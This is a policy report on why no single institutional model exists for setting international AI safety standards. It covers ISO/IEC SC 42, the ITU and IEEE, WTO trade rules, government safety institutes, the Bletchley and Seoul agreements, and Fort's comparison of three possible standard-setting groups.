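# Why There Is No Single Model for Setting International AI Safety Standards

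## What an international safety standard is

International AI safety standards are agreed documents, usable in more than one country, that set out how to build, test, describe or manage advanced AI systems so that they do less harm. The bodies that write them, or want to, include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the European Union, government institutes that test AI models, and the AI companies. The countries that matter, including the United States and China, have not agreed on an arrangement for writing them. Much of the difficulty comes from what a standard is and how it becomes binding.

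### Standards, and what makes one international

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes standards from the voluntary guidelines that government agencies regularly publish for private firms, which do not become standards however many firms follow them. NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework is a guideline in this sense, and a company's published safety policy is at most a guideline.

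A standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the treaty that governs product rules, defines a "standard" as a document with which compliance is voluntary and a "technical regulation" as one with which compliance is mandatory.

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi's study based on interviews with 50 standards experts, finds no agreement on what makes a standard "international". In the narrow sense, an international standard comes from a body such as ISO, IEC or the ITU, with formal procedures for reaching consensus and wide recognition among governments. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli use a wider sense, which covers any rules from expert bodies that prescribe, in law or in practice, the quality or performance of a product or procedure. This includes rules from industry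 consortia and open-source communities. Roberts and Ziosi use the narrow sense because the wide one covers too many kinds of document to analyse together. If every leading laboratory came to use the same test for dangerous capabilities, the test could count as an international standard in the wide sense, but in the narrow sense it would be an industry practice until a body such as ISO formally adopted it.

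Membership differs even among the recognised bodies. ISO and IEC each have one member organisation per country, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*. But organisations can join the ITU, a United Nations agency, directly. Its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) works worldwide without formal authorisation from governments. Europe has regional bodies, and most countries have a national body, such as the British Standards Institution.

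### Five types of standard

The AI Standards Hub sorts standards by what they do. *Terminology* standards define terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for "AI system", among other terms. *Process and management* standards describe how an organisation should run its affairs. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, which a company can meet without any particular model passing a specific test. *Measurement* standards define metrics and reference points, as ISO/IEC 4213 does for the performance of systems that classify or recommend things. *Product testing and performance* standards set out repeatable tests and the results a product should reach. For example, the ITU's F.781.2 contains test protocols and evidence thresholds for medical software that uses AI. *Interface* standards let systems work together, as the ITU's Y.3176 does by helping operators integrate AI into communication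 networks.

Roberts and Ziosi observe that companies need little encouragement to adopt interface standards. A firm that builds railway wagons to the wrong gauge, for example, cannot sell them. AI models mostly do not have to fit together the way wagons and track do. Safety standards address harm to other people, and a company that ignores one can still sell a working product. Some outside pressure therefore has to make adoption worthwhile, whether from regulators, customers or the company's reputation.

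### From a draft to an obligation

That pressure reaches a company through a chain of steps: drafting, adoption, reference in a law or contract, conformity assessment (checking that someone has met the standard) and accreditation (confirming that the checker is competent). A requirement to *test a frontier model for cyber misuse before release* shows how much each step leaves undecided. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. Something like this testing already happens in the United States without a standard. NIST describes voluntary agreements that give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to frontier developers' models before release for national security evaluations, and the center's testing includes cyber risk.

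NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* treats the research that precedes drafting as part of a standard's life cycle, because a committee cannot agree on a test that nobody yet knows how to run. The committee then has to define its terms. It must decide whether computing power or test scores determine which models are at the frontier. "Cyber misuse" might mean finding unknown flaws in software, writing working attacks, or coaching a beginner through an old attack. "Release" could mean the first sale or the developer's first internal use. Testers also need to know how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, and whether its safeguards stay on.

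The committee must also decide which provisions are requirements and which are guidelines. *Role of standards*, from the US telecommunications policy agency NTIA, notes that requirements use "shall". A company can claim to follow a standard without following its guidelines. People who sent comments to the NTIA criticised AI standards for being relatively non-normative. A cyber standard could have this weakness if it described the test in full but didn't give the result at which a model is too dangerous to release.

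Roberts and Ziosi doubt that a standards committee could write the whole test. A standard for a shipping container can give every dimension a manufacturer needs, but AI testing methods change faster than formal procedures allow. Roberts and Ziosi therefore expect standards to describe the general process and leave the details to more detailed "specifications" from more agile groups, such as industry consortia and government safety institutes. Under this arrangement, a developer following the standard would test for cyber misuse and document the method, using tasks and scoring set out in a specification. ISO and IEC are working on such general standards, including a series on testing AI that NIST listed in March 2026 among the projects it was contributing to. Two parts of the series cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

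Adoption is the step in which a national or regional body decides whether to issue the international text as its own standard. The British Standards Institution usually adopts ISO and IEC standards unless it has specific reasons not to. Another country might adopt the cyber test but change the threshold, or adopt one edition and not the next. The adopted text remains voluntary.

A legislature can make a standard mandatory by citing it in law. The EU takes a milder approach with certain European standards, presuming that a company that meets the standard complies with the law while letting companies prove compliance in other ways. Buyers can also require a standard in their contracts. Roberts and Ziosi think this route is weaker for general-purpose AI than for ordinary supply chains, where a few very large customers can dictate terms, because an AI model's customers are spread over many industries.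 For the cyber test, the law or contract has to specify what follows from a bad result, which could be a delay, extra safeguards, a call to a ministry, or nothing.

In **conformity assessment**, the supplier may simply declare that it complies, an outside laboratory may run the test, or an auditor may inspect the records. Certification is a further step, which *Discerning Signal from Noise* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2023) defines as an independent body attesting, usually with a mark or label, that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet objective standards. Someone must decide who runs the cyber test and whether the certificate covers the model or the company. Experts told Roberts and Ziosi that certifying the organisation may work better, because models change constantly and a certificate for one might soon lose its value. A company certificate would last longer and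 would show a foreign regulator that the company tests its models, but it would show very little about how well the newest model writes attack code.

A certificate is only as reliable as the certifier that issues it, so accreditation bodies assess whether certifiers are competent. The Standards Council of Canada does this in Canada, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets out the competence that auditors of AI management systems need. Testing a frontier model by attacking it requires different skills from auditing a management system. A government would have to decide who can judge those skills, and whether a foreign accreditor may do so.

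The science is more advanced for some links than for others. NIST ranks terminology and testing methods as urgently needed and ready for standardisation, while conformity assessment and test datasets need more scientific work first. A country could therefore have a reasonably good written test for cyber misuse years before it has a certificate that another country has reason to trust.

### The World Trade Organization's part

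*Definition of the Concept 'International Standard' in the TBT Agreement* points out that the WTO does not write standards. But the WTO does give international standards legal weight. Under Article 2.4 of its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards, or on the relevant parts of them. This duty also covers standards that are about to be completed. It does not apply where the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective.

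Governments that follow international standards also gain some legal protection. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation serves one of the objectives the treaty lists, such as national security or human health and safety, and accords with the relevant international standards, the WTO presumes that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that complains has to show otherwise. Article 5.4 extends the duty to conformity assessment. Governments must start from international guides and recommendations unless these are inappropriate for them, for reasons that can include national security. A country that wanted its own cyber test could cite national security as a reason.

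All this makes it valuable for a document to count as international. The treaty defines an international body by its membership, which must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, and the definition names no organisation. In 2000 the committee that oversees the treaty agreed on six principles for developing international standards. The WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) gives them in full:

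- *Transparency*: the body announces new work early, makes drafts available and allows time for written comments.
- *Openness*: relevant bodies from all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage, voting included.
- *Impartiality and consensus*: the process favours no supplier, country or region, and seeks to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- *Effectiveness and relevance*: standards respond to regulatory needs, markets and science, and where possible specify performance in preference to design.
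- *Coherence*: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- *Development dimension*: the body looks for tangible ways to help developing countries participate.

Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, takes the decision to mean that a standard is international because of the process used to develop it, regardless of which body issues it. On this reading, a new organisation could qualify alongside ISO. A club of like-minded governments or a consortium that admits only AI companies would struggle to qualify, because neither is open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member.

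It is unclear how far the treaty applies to AI, because it excludes services. A medical device that contains AI is plainly a product, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues that AI blurs the boundary between the two. A rule on testing frontier models before release might therefore fall outside the treaty. Roberts and Ziosi, citing the trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz, add that the exceptions in Article 2.4 are broad enough for countries' standards to diverge in practice.

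For now, the treaty may do more for AI through its disclosure duties. When no relevant international standard exists and a planned regulation could significantly affect trade, Article 2.9 requires a government to notify the other members, supply the draft on request and take their comments into account. The government may skip these steps if an urgent safety or national security problem arises, but it must notify the others once it has adopted the rule. The committee also scheduled a session on international AI standardisation for 11 November 2025.

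### Three questions and four degrees

In this report, an institutional model specifies who takes part in setting standards, how they decide, and what force the standards have. At ISO, national standards bodies decide by consensus, backed by one vote per country, and the standards are not binding until a law or contract makes them so. Proposals for new arrangements often differ mainly in who takes part. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) sets out three: one for the governments that signed a declaration on AI in Seoul, one that joins the United States and China, and one open to the whole world.

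Some of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that efforts to include more people had slowed standards work, because newcomers reopened points on which the committee had nearly agreed. Each country has one vote, but large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once and so have influence over several votes. A government may accept a rival's help in writing a voluntary guide but object once the same text determines which products can enter its market.

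Even if no single model becomes dominant, separate standards can be interoperable, meaning that work done to meet one counts wholly or partly towards meeting another. There are four degrees of interoperability.

*Shared terms* are the least demanding, but they still take effort. ISO/IEC 22989 describes an AI system as one that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives". The definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "explicit or implicit objectives", which more easily covers a system pursuing a goal that nobody wrote down. Two laws that regulate "AI systems" can therefore apply to different things if they define the term differently.

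*Comparable measurements* require a number to mean the same thing in both places. Suppose one institute gives a model fifty attempts at each hacking task and a full set of software tools, while another gives it one attempt and no tools. Both report the share of tasks solved, but nobody can usefully compare the two figures without knowing how the tests differed.

With *accepted test results*, a regulator relies on a foreign laboratory's report instead of repeating the test, but still judges whether the result is good enough. Under Article 6.1 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should accept foreign results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Accreditation counts as one sign of a laboratory's competence.

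With *accepted certificates*, one country also lets a certifier in another decide whether the requirement has been met. Governments can arrange this through mutual recognition agreements, in which each side accepts the other's results or certificates. Article 6.3 encourages governments to negotiate such agreements but does not oblige them to conclude any. The WTO's list of methods also includes unilateral recognition, which needs no treaty, and networks of accreditation bodies that vouch for one another.

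A test for cyber misuse is poorly suited to the last two degrees. Its tasks and results can help an attacker, so the country holding them has good reason to keep them secret, even though a foreign regulator would want to inspect them.

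## The established standards bodies take up AI, 2017 to 2026

The oldest candidate for a common model is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, a joint committee that ISO and IEC formed in 1987 to write standards for information technology. ISO dates the subcommittee's creation to 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The United States provides the chair and the secretariat, and a Chinese convenor leads one of the working groups, so the two rivals already draft AI standards in the same committee.

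### How SC 42 makes a standard

ISO and IEC use a system of one vote per country. Participating members agree to vote and contribute to the work, while observing members receive the documents and may comment. Both membership and output have grown quickly.

| | December 2020 | 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 31 | 39 | 49 |
| Observing members | 16 | 26 | 26 |
| Standards published | 6 | 31 | 40 |
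| Standards in preparation | 22 | 35 | 61 |

The figures for 2020 come from ISO and those for 2025 from the committee. The committee's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) gives slightly different figures for 2024 from those in the table: 32 published standards, 44 active projects and either 40 or 45 participating members, depending on the page. The following year the committee published eight documents and added 17 projects, so it is taking on projects about twice as fast as it finishes them.

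A standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national body. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook the two organisations share, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve the proposal, and in a committee of this size at least five must promise to supply experts. A working group then writes a draft, and the committee comments on it until it reaches consensus, meaning no important party still firmly objects on a point of substance. All national members of ISO and IEC then have twelve weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text still needs technical changes, a final eight-week ballot follows with the same thresholds. After publication, members review the standard at least every five years and confirm, revise or withdraw it.

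Abstentions do not count in these ballots. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that members from the Global South often abstain because they have taken less part in the discussions. About a third of SC 42's members are developing countries, but the delegations that follow a project closely have more say over the result than the membership list suggests.

ISO gives most projects 18, 24 or 36 months. Many of the proposals that ISO (2026) listed in July had the 36-month timetable, and members often had about twelve weeks to decide whether the work should start. Even updating vocabulary can take this long. In April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) extended the timetable for amending ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on AI terms, to 36 months. The amendment, which adds terms for advanced AI, was due for publication in October 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT.

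ISO and its national members sell the finished standards and rely partly on the income. The price is trivial for an AI company but more of an obstacle for a student, a journalist or a small charity that wants to check what a company has promised to do.

### Cihon's argument for using these bodies

In *Standards for AI Governance*, published when SC 42 was a year old, Cihon (2019) argued for governing advanced AI through existing standards bodies. He worried that countries competing for the AI industry would weaken their oversight. National rules cannot fully solve that problem, and a new international agency would have to be designed from scratch. ISO and IEC already had members around the world, favoured technical argument over political weight, and had experience getting experts who disagree to settle on a text. If governments later created a specialised agency, it could take over the existing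 standards.

Cihon uses the term *network standards* for standards that companies adopt for their own benefit, such as interface standards, and *enforced standards* for those that need outside pressure, as most AI safety standards do.

Cihon argued that ISO doesn't have to supply that pressure itself, because laws and purchasing contracts can. A company that one country regulates also has a reason to want the same rule for its competitors abroad. His example is DuPont, which lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after American regulation constrained its own business.

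Cihon's best evidence that a costly voluntary standard can spread is ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. By 2017 companies in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. He conceded that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expected AI standards to be only a partial solution too.

He also thought that commercial pressure to follow a standard weakens the further an activity is from an ordinary sale. This limit matters for frontier models because a customer can ask for a certificate before buying a product, but there is no customer when a laboratory trains an experimental model and uses it internally. Cihon found no precedent for a standard governing fundamental research and thought such a standard unlikely without a concerted effort by AI researchers.

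Some of what Cihon recommended has happened. He wanted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, to become a formal liaison of the standards committees so that it could contribute to and follow their work. ISO now lists it as a liaison of SC 42, together with the OECD and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The list doesn't include the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' safety association, or any government safety institute, though an institute can still contribute through its country's delegation. In other respects little has changed. Cihon noted in 2019 that the leading AI laboratories were conspicuously absent and that the work centred on market efficiency and ethics. In 2024 Fort, who goes on to rate SC 42 as a venue for frontier safety, described the work's focus the same way.

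### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on AI management systems, in December 2023. An organisation that follows it decides which activities the management system covers, adopts an AI policy and makes named people responsible for it. It must assess its AI systems' risks, decide how to address those risks, and consider the systems' effects on individuals and society. It must also keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists controls to choose from, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

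The committee has since published supporting documents for it. ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for auditors, followed in July 2025 and should make certificates from different auditors roughly equivalent.

None of these documents limits how dangerous a model may be. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks whether it has a sound process and follows it. Two developers might each find that a new model gives a beginner real help in making a pathogen. Both could keep their certificates even if one withheld its model and the other recorded the risk, added a filter it considered sufficient, and released its model. Certificates also normally run for three years, with yearly checks, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

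A certificate can still be useful to a foreign regulator, because it is evidence that somebody in the company is responsible for risk and that the company has records the regulator can ask for. Companies have also begun to use the standard, and Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as one example. Their interviewees described this uptake as an exception, since few companies had adopted other international AI standards.

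### The ITU and IEEE

ISO is a non-governmental organisation, and many of its members are private bodies. The ITU has member states, which give it the broadest formal standing of any standards body and make it a natural choice for governments that want technical rules under state control. Governments that prefer industry to lead have less reason to bring frontier AI there. Experts also disagree about the quality of ITU members' proposals.

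The ITU's AI work has stayed close to its origins in telecommunications. It has studied machine learning in future networks and benchmarks for AI in health care. It also runs a collaboration with ISO and IEC on the authenticity of AI-generated media. The ITU says this collaboration has mapped existing standards and identified gaps. Cihon left the ITU out of his analysis because its remit had historically been narrower.

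IEEE is an engineers' professional organisation with a strong American presence. Individual experts and companies develop its standards, without national delegations. It began work on AI before ISO and IEC, starting a series on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. One project in the series covered fail-safe design, including procedures for measuring and certifying a system's ability to fail safely. IEEE has since published a standard on algorithmic bias and begun one on criteria for evaluating large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

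Cihon still considered SC 42 the better place to work, because governments were more likely to enforce its standards. He found national regulations that required ISO standards but no comparable mandate for an IEEE standard. IEEE had declared only in 2017 that it followed the WTO's principles for international standards, and nobody had tested that claim in a dispute. States also have more influence in ISO and IEC, and he thought this influence had helped past standards take effect. A body that lets engineers join and draft without waiting for a national position may well write a better test, but governments have less reason to impose a test they didn't help write.

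### The Oxford interviews

Roberts and Ziosi tested these hopes against experience in June 2025. They interviewed people who write standards, people in rival organisations such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who have to use the results. They chose this mix because committee members have an interest in their own committee's importance. Much of the process is also secret or unrecorded, and no public dataset shows which companies have adopted which AI standards.

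Their example was fairness in language models. Older bias standards suit systems that classify people, such as a program that accepts or rejects job applicants, because an auditor can compare acceptance rates between demographic groups. A language model produces text for many purposes, and its bias may lie in how it describes people as much as in any decision. So there is less agreement on what makes a model fair, and SC 42 cannot publish a standard without agreement.

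Differences in law make this harder. Under an American rule of thumb, a selection process may be discriminatory if it selects members of a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. One interviewee said that a system built to this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. Some experts concluded that standards bodies should avoid such questions, while others thought these bodies could give technical guidance without choosing an ethical position. An existing ISO/IEC report on bias takes a cautious approach, treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not addressing fairness directly.

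The interviewees said adoption is low because consortia and safety institutes publish guidance and benchmarks that serve much the same purpose as formal standards, and companies feel overwhelmed by the choice. A joint database from the ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and other bodies contains more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*.

Taking part also takes a lot of time. One expert estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that well-paid industry representatives spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Yet some of the most important AI companies hardly took part. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI had no tradition of standards work and little incentive to learn it.

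Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO, IEC and the ITU should standardise "trailing-edge" problems, where practice has settled, and leave "leading-edge" ones to the groups that write specifications. They reject replacing the old bodies altogether on the model of the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose internet protocols prevailed over ISO's, because those protocols were interface standards, which companies adopt without outside pressure.

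Fairness is an imperfect guide to the standards that would matter most for frontier models, and the study does not present it as representative. Governments disagree far more about fair hiring than about whether a chatbot should help someone build a biological weapon, so differences in values may be a smaller problem for standards on dangerous capabilities. Keeping those standards up to date is probably harder than it is for fairness, because researchers have studied bias in simpler systems for years, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities keep changing.

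### Seoul and the search for a frontier standard

ISO, IEC and the ITU had a chance to respond to these criticisms at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, the second in a series that began in New Delhi in 2024. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) forecast more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reported about 270 from 49 countries.

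The three organisations issued a joint Seoul Statement with four commitments. They promised to consider how AI affects people and society when they write standards, to deepen their understanding of how standards relate to human rights, to strengthen an inclusive community for developing and applying standards, and to work with companies on training and capacity building. The first two commitments address the complaint that engineers' committees handle social questions badly. The statement sets no deadlines, does not divide the work among the three organisations, and makes no commitment on frontier models. It also does not cover how to set standards faster or how to involve the frontier developers.

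In September 2025, SC 42's new projects included work on reporting AI incidents, addressing risks in generative AI, and a series on testing AI systems. None was specifically about frontier models. Its working group on computational approaches put a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) on its roadmap, but scheduled it for at least five years ahead.

The closest thing to a frontier safety standard came from Singapore in April 2026. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes a proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to standardise how testers benchmark and red-team generative AI systems, and calls it the first international standard of its kind. SC 42 was to discuss it in Singapore that month, and Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* (2026) noted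 that the standard was still unconfirmed. Seven months earlier, the committee's roadmap had reserved the same number for a different document, on systems that keep learning after deployment, and put it at least five years away. The change suggests that the committee can shift its priorities when a member pushes for it.

Frontier models are generative AI systems, so the standard would apply to them. It would help most by making measurements comparable, but it would not settle which results should stop a release. On a 36-month timetable, a project that began in mid-2026 would not produce a published standard until mid-2029.

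### Can the old bodies adapt?

ISO and IEC have quicker routes. A committee can publish a *technical specification* when experts have not yet reached the agreement that a full standard needs. An outside organisation can write a *Publicly Available Specification* (PAS) and submit it for approval, and a fast-track procedure shortens the process for some existing documents. ISO's committees also write PASs, and in February 2026 ISO listed two proposed PASs on AI safety in road vehicles.

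The quicker routes do not always save time. Several technical specifications on ISO's July 2026 list had 36-month timetables, the same as full standards. Roberts and Ziosi add that even the accelerated procedures are slow compared with AI development, and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to push through a text that suits it. A PAS from MLCommons might be technically sound when it reached the committee, but governments would then be voting on a document that the industry had largely written.

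Industry's influence is already hard to judge from a list of countries. SC 42's plan lists David Filip, the convenor of the working group on trustworthiness, under Ireland's standards body. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean organisation that promotes AI testing, describes him as senior director of standards at Huawei's Irish research centre. The rules allow this, and convenors must act for the committee as a whole. But the Irish listing will do little to reassure a government that objects to a Chinese company's role in AI rules, and a Chinese official could raise the same objection to American companies in other delegations.

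The better defence of SC 42 is its wide membership. Its 49 voting countries include both the United States and China, so its texts are hard to dismiss as one side's project. Business groups value it for this reason. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce argues that international standards can bridge differences between national laws and spare governments from writing technical requirements that add needless cost. The Chamber represents companies that would save money this way, but smaller countries would save too, since they could not easily write such requirements themselves.

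Trade law gives the committee a limited advantage. It is unclear whether the WTO's agreement covers AI services, and Cihon concluded that the agreement could not spread standards for basic AI research because it covers only products and related processes. The committee's practical advantage is that regulators already know how to use its documents, but European standards bodies have agreed to adopt some ISO/IEC texts for the EU's AI Act and judged others inadequate for it.

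SC 42 can therefore supply vocabulary, management practices and probably a general method for testing. Countries that distrust each other can accept all of these because none of them determines whether a particular model is safe to release. A standard that did would require expertise found mostly in the AI companies and a few government laboratories. It would also need approval from at least two-thirds of the participating members who voted, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.

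## Government safety institutes and three proposed models, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023 the British and American governments began to build some of the expertise that SC 42 lacked. Both announced AI safety institutes at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to TIME, the institutes were meant to give governments the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves.

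Fort and two colleagues defined safety institutes as "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions". Their functions were to test models, carry out research, issue guidance and work with their counterparts abroad. Most could not stop a release or fine a company, and they depended on developers for access. By August 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had institutes. Many people also counted the EU's AI Office, although it is part of the European Commission and helps to enforce the AI Act.

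Only some of these bodies had a role in standards. The American institute, part of NIST, was responsible for facilitating "the development of trusted standards". The AI Office oversaw the standards that European bodies were writing for the AI Act. The British institute had no such role, though Fort considered it an international leader in AI safety.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

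The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks while each developed its own policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group adopted the more detailed Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* found that it mostly repeated the Bletchley commitments. One addition was that countries' approaches to governing AI should be interoperable.

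The same eleven signatories annexed a second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it they listed possible joint work, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating evaluations. Standards come up once, near the end, where one of the reasons given for coordinating is to "promote the development and adoption of international standards". The signatories did not decide who would develop these standards, or whether they would be ISO's or new ones of their own. The UK government announced that the countries would align their work on "research, standards and testing", but the signatories had stated only an intention to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable.

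Ministers from a larger group met the following day. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia were among the signatories of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China attended the summit but did not sign. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. Sixteen AI companies also promised to publish their own policies on such thresholds.

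An agreed threshold would have specified the test result that should stop a release, which SC 42's planned testing standard leaves out. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) hoped later summits would turn the plan into explicit agreements and eventually standards. But the governments had only agreed to look for thresholds, and the companies were free to choose their own.

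### The Network's founding meeting

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as chair. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement but were not among the founding members. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States had announced in September that Kenya would be the last member added for the time being.

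The U.S. Department of Commerce hoped the Network would help avoid "a patchwork of global governance". The Network's members chose four priorities, none of which was writing standards: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. In their mission statement, they said they wanted to support "interoperable principles and best practices", which an institute can adopt without the formal approval that a standard needs.

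In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) listed standards among the subjects to prioritize. They suggested starting with safety frameworks, the documents in which companies state which capabilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond.

In 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*. The network's members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. "Actionable" meant that an assessment should lead to suitable safeguards, for example by comparing the risk with a limit set in advance, but the members did not propose a limit. Each member also kept the "flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" assessments under its own rules, so two institutes could follow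 the statement and still disagree about whether a model was safe to release.

American, British and Singaporean experts led the Network's first joint test, an evaluation of Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had made public. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made things up when working from a given text. The Commerce Department reported that small differences in method, and in how testers optimised the model, could affect the results.

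None of these subjects was a dangerous capability, but if cooperating institutes can get different results from the same public model on ordinary tasks, a shared threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons would be of little use until they agreed on a test method. From 2025, the Network concentrated on measurement.

### Fort's three models

Fort published a paper in September 2024, two months before the San Francisco meeting, on how the institutes could contribute to international standards. She compared three groups of countries that might write those standards.

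She judged each group by three criteria. *Responsiveness* is the ability to write standards quickly and revise them as AI changes. *Legitimacy* requires a broad range of participants, protection against industry capture, and endorsement by all the relevant countries. *Expertise* is the technical knowledge to write a standard specific enough for someone to check objectively whether a company has met it.

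| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Most suitable standards | Fort's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Process and management; testing and measurement | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management | Plans for responding to incidents |
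| Globally inclusive (ISO/IEC) | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interface | Shared methods for interpretability |

In the *Seoul signatories* model, the signatories would write standards for themselves through the Network. Fort expected a small group of fairly like-minded governments to agree quickly and to revise the standards regularly. The institutes would supply the expertise, and their research could feed directly into the standards. She rated the model's legitimacy low because most of the members are rich countries. China might reject the standards, and established standards bodies might resent losing their position.

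Even so, Fort thought the group's standards could spread through what she called "the AISI effect", by analogy with the influence of EU rules on companies and governments elsewhere. Other countries might copy the standards because they trusted the institutes, especially if the standards became binding in the member countries. She considered this group the best place to agree on safety thresholds, since its members have similar values and appetites for risk. The members could later submit their standards to SC 42.

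Most of the institutes would have needed a broader mandate and more staff to do this. Some signatories did not yet have an institute.

Fort saw *talks between the United States and China* as a way to reduce dangerous competition between the two leading AI powers. China had no official safety institute at the time, but she named two possible counterparts: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which was working on domestic AI standards, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. She rated this model's responsiveness as medium. Two countries with a direct interest in the subject could move faster than ISO, but China might not want to join a forum full of American allies, in which case the talks could involve only the two governments.

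Such talks would probably take place in private, without industry, civil society or most of the world's countries. Fort still rated their legitimacy medium, because other countries would probably adopt a standard that both powers supported. Both powers also have AI specialists and people with long experience of ISO and the ITU. She recommended starting with plans for responding to incidents, which could build trust and establish a minimum level of safety. She saw American suspicion of China's role in international standards as the main obstacle.

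The *globally inclusive* option is SC 42. Fort rated its legitimacy high because ISO has a long record and countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia take part. She rated its responsiveness low because it drafts standards slowly and reviews them infrequently. She also rated its expertise low because its members are general standards organisations, which have to collect technical opinions from interested parties at home and may end up representing industry.

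Safety institutes could help by advising their national delegations or by sending experts to the working groups. This was the easiest of the three options to put into practice, since every country with an institute already belonged to SC 42. But it would give the institutes the smallest role.

Fort concluded that the three efforts should run side by side, each producing the standards it was suited to. The institutes would take part in all three and keep them consistent.

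### How well the argument holds up

The ratings are Fort's own judgments. She had good evidence that ISO is slow, but neither of the other groups had ever written an AI standard, so she could not compare their speed. She also did not define what separates a high rating from a medium one. She writes that the Seoul group's exclusivity "might slightly decrease its legitimacy", which is hard to reconcile with a low rating.

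Legitimacy is the least clear of the criteria because it combines wide participation with the consent of the most important countries. The Seoul group has eleven signatories, yet Fort rates it below an arrangement between just the US and China. The ranking makes sense only if China's agreement counts for more than the number of participants. That is a reasonable view for frontier safety, since a standard that China ignores doesn't cover some of the leading developers. A government in Africa or Latin America might rank the two arrangements the other way, or see little difference between them.

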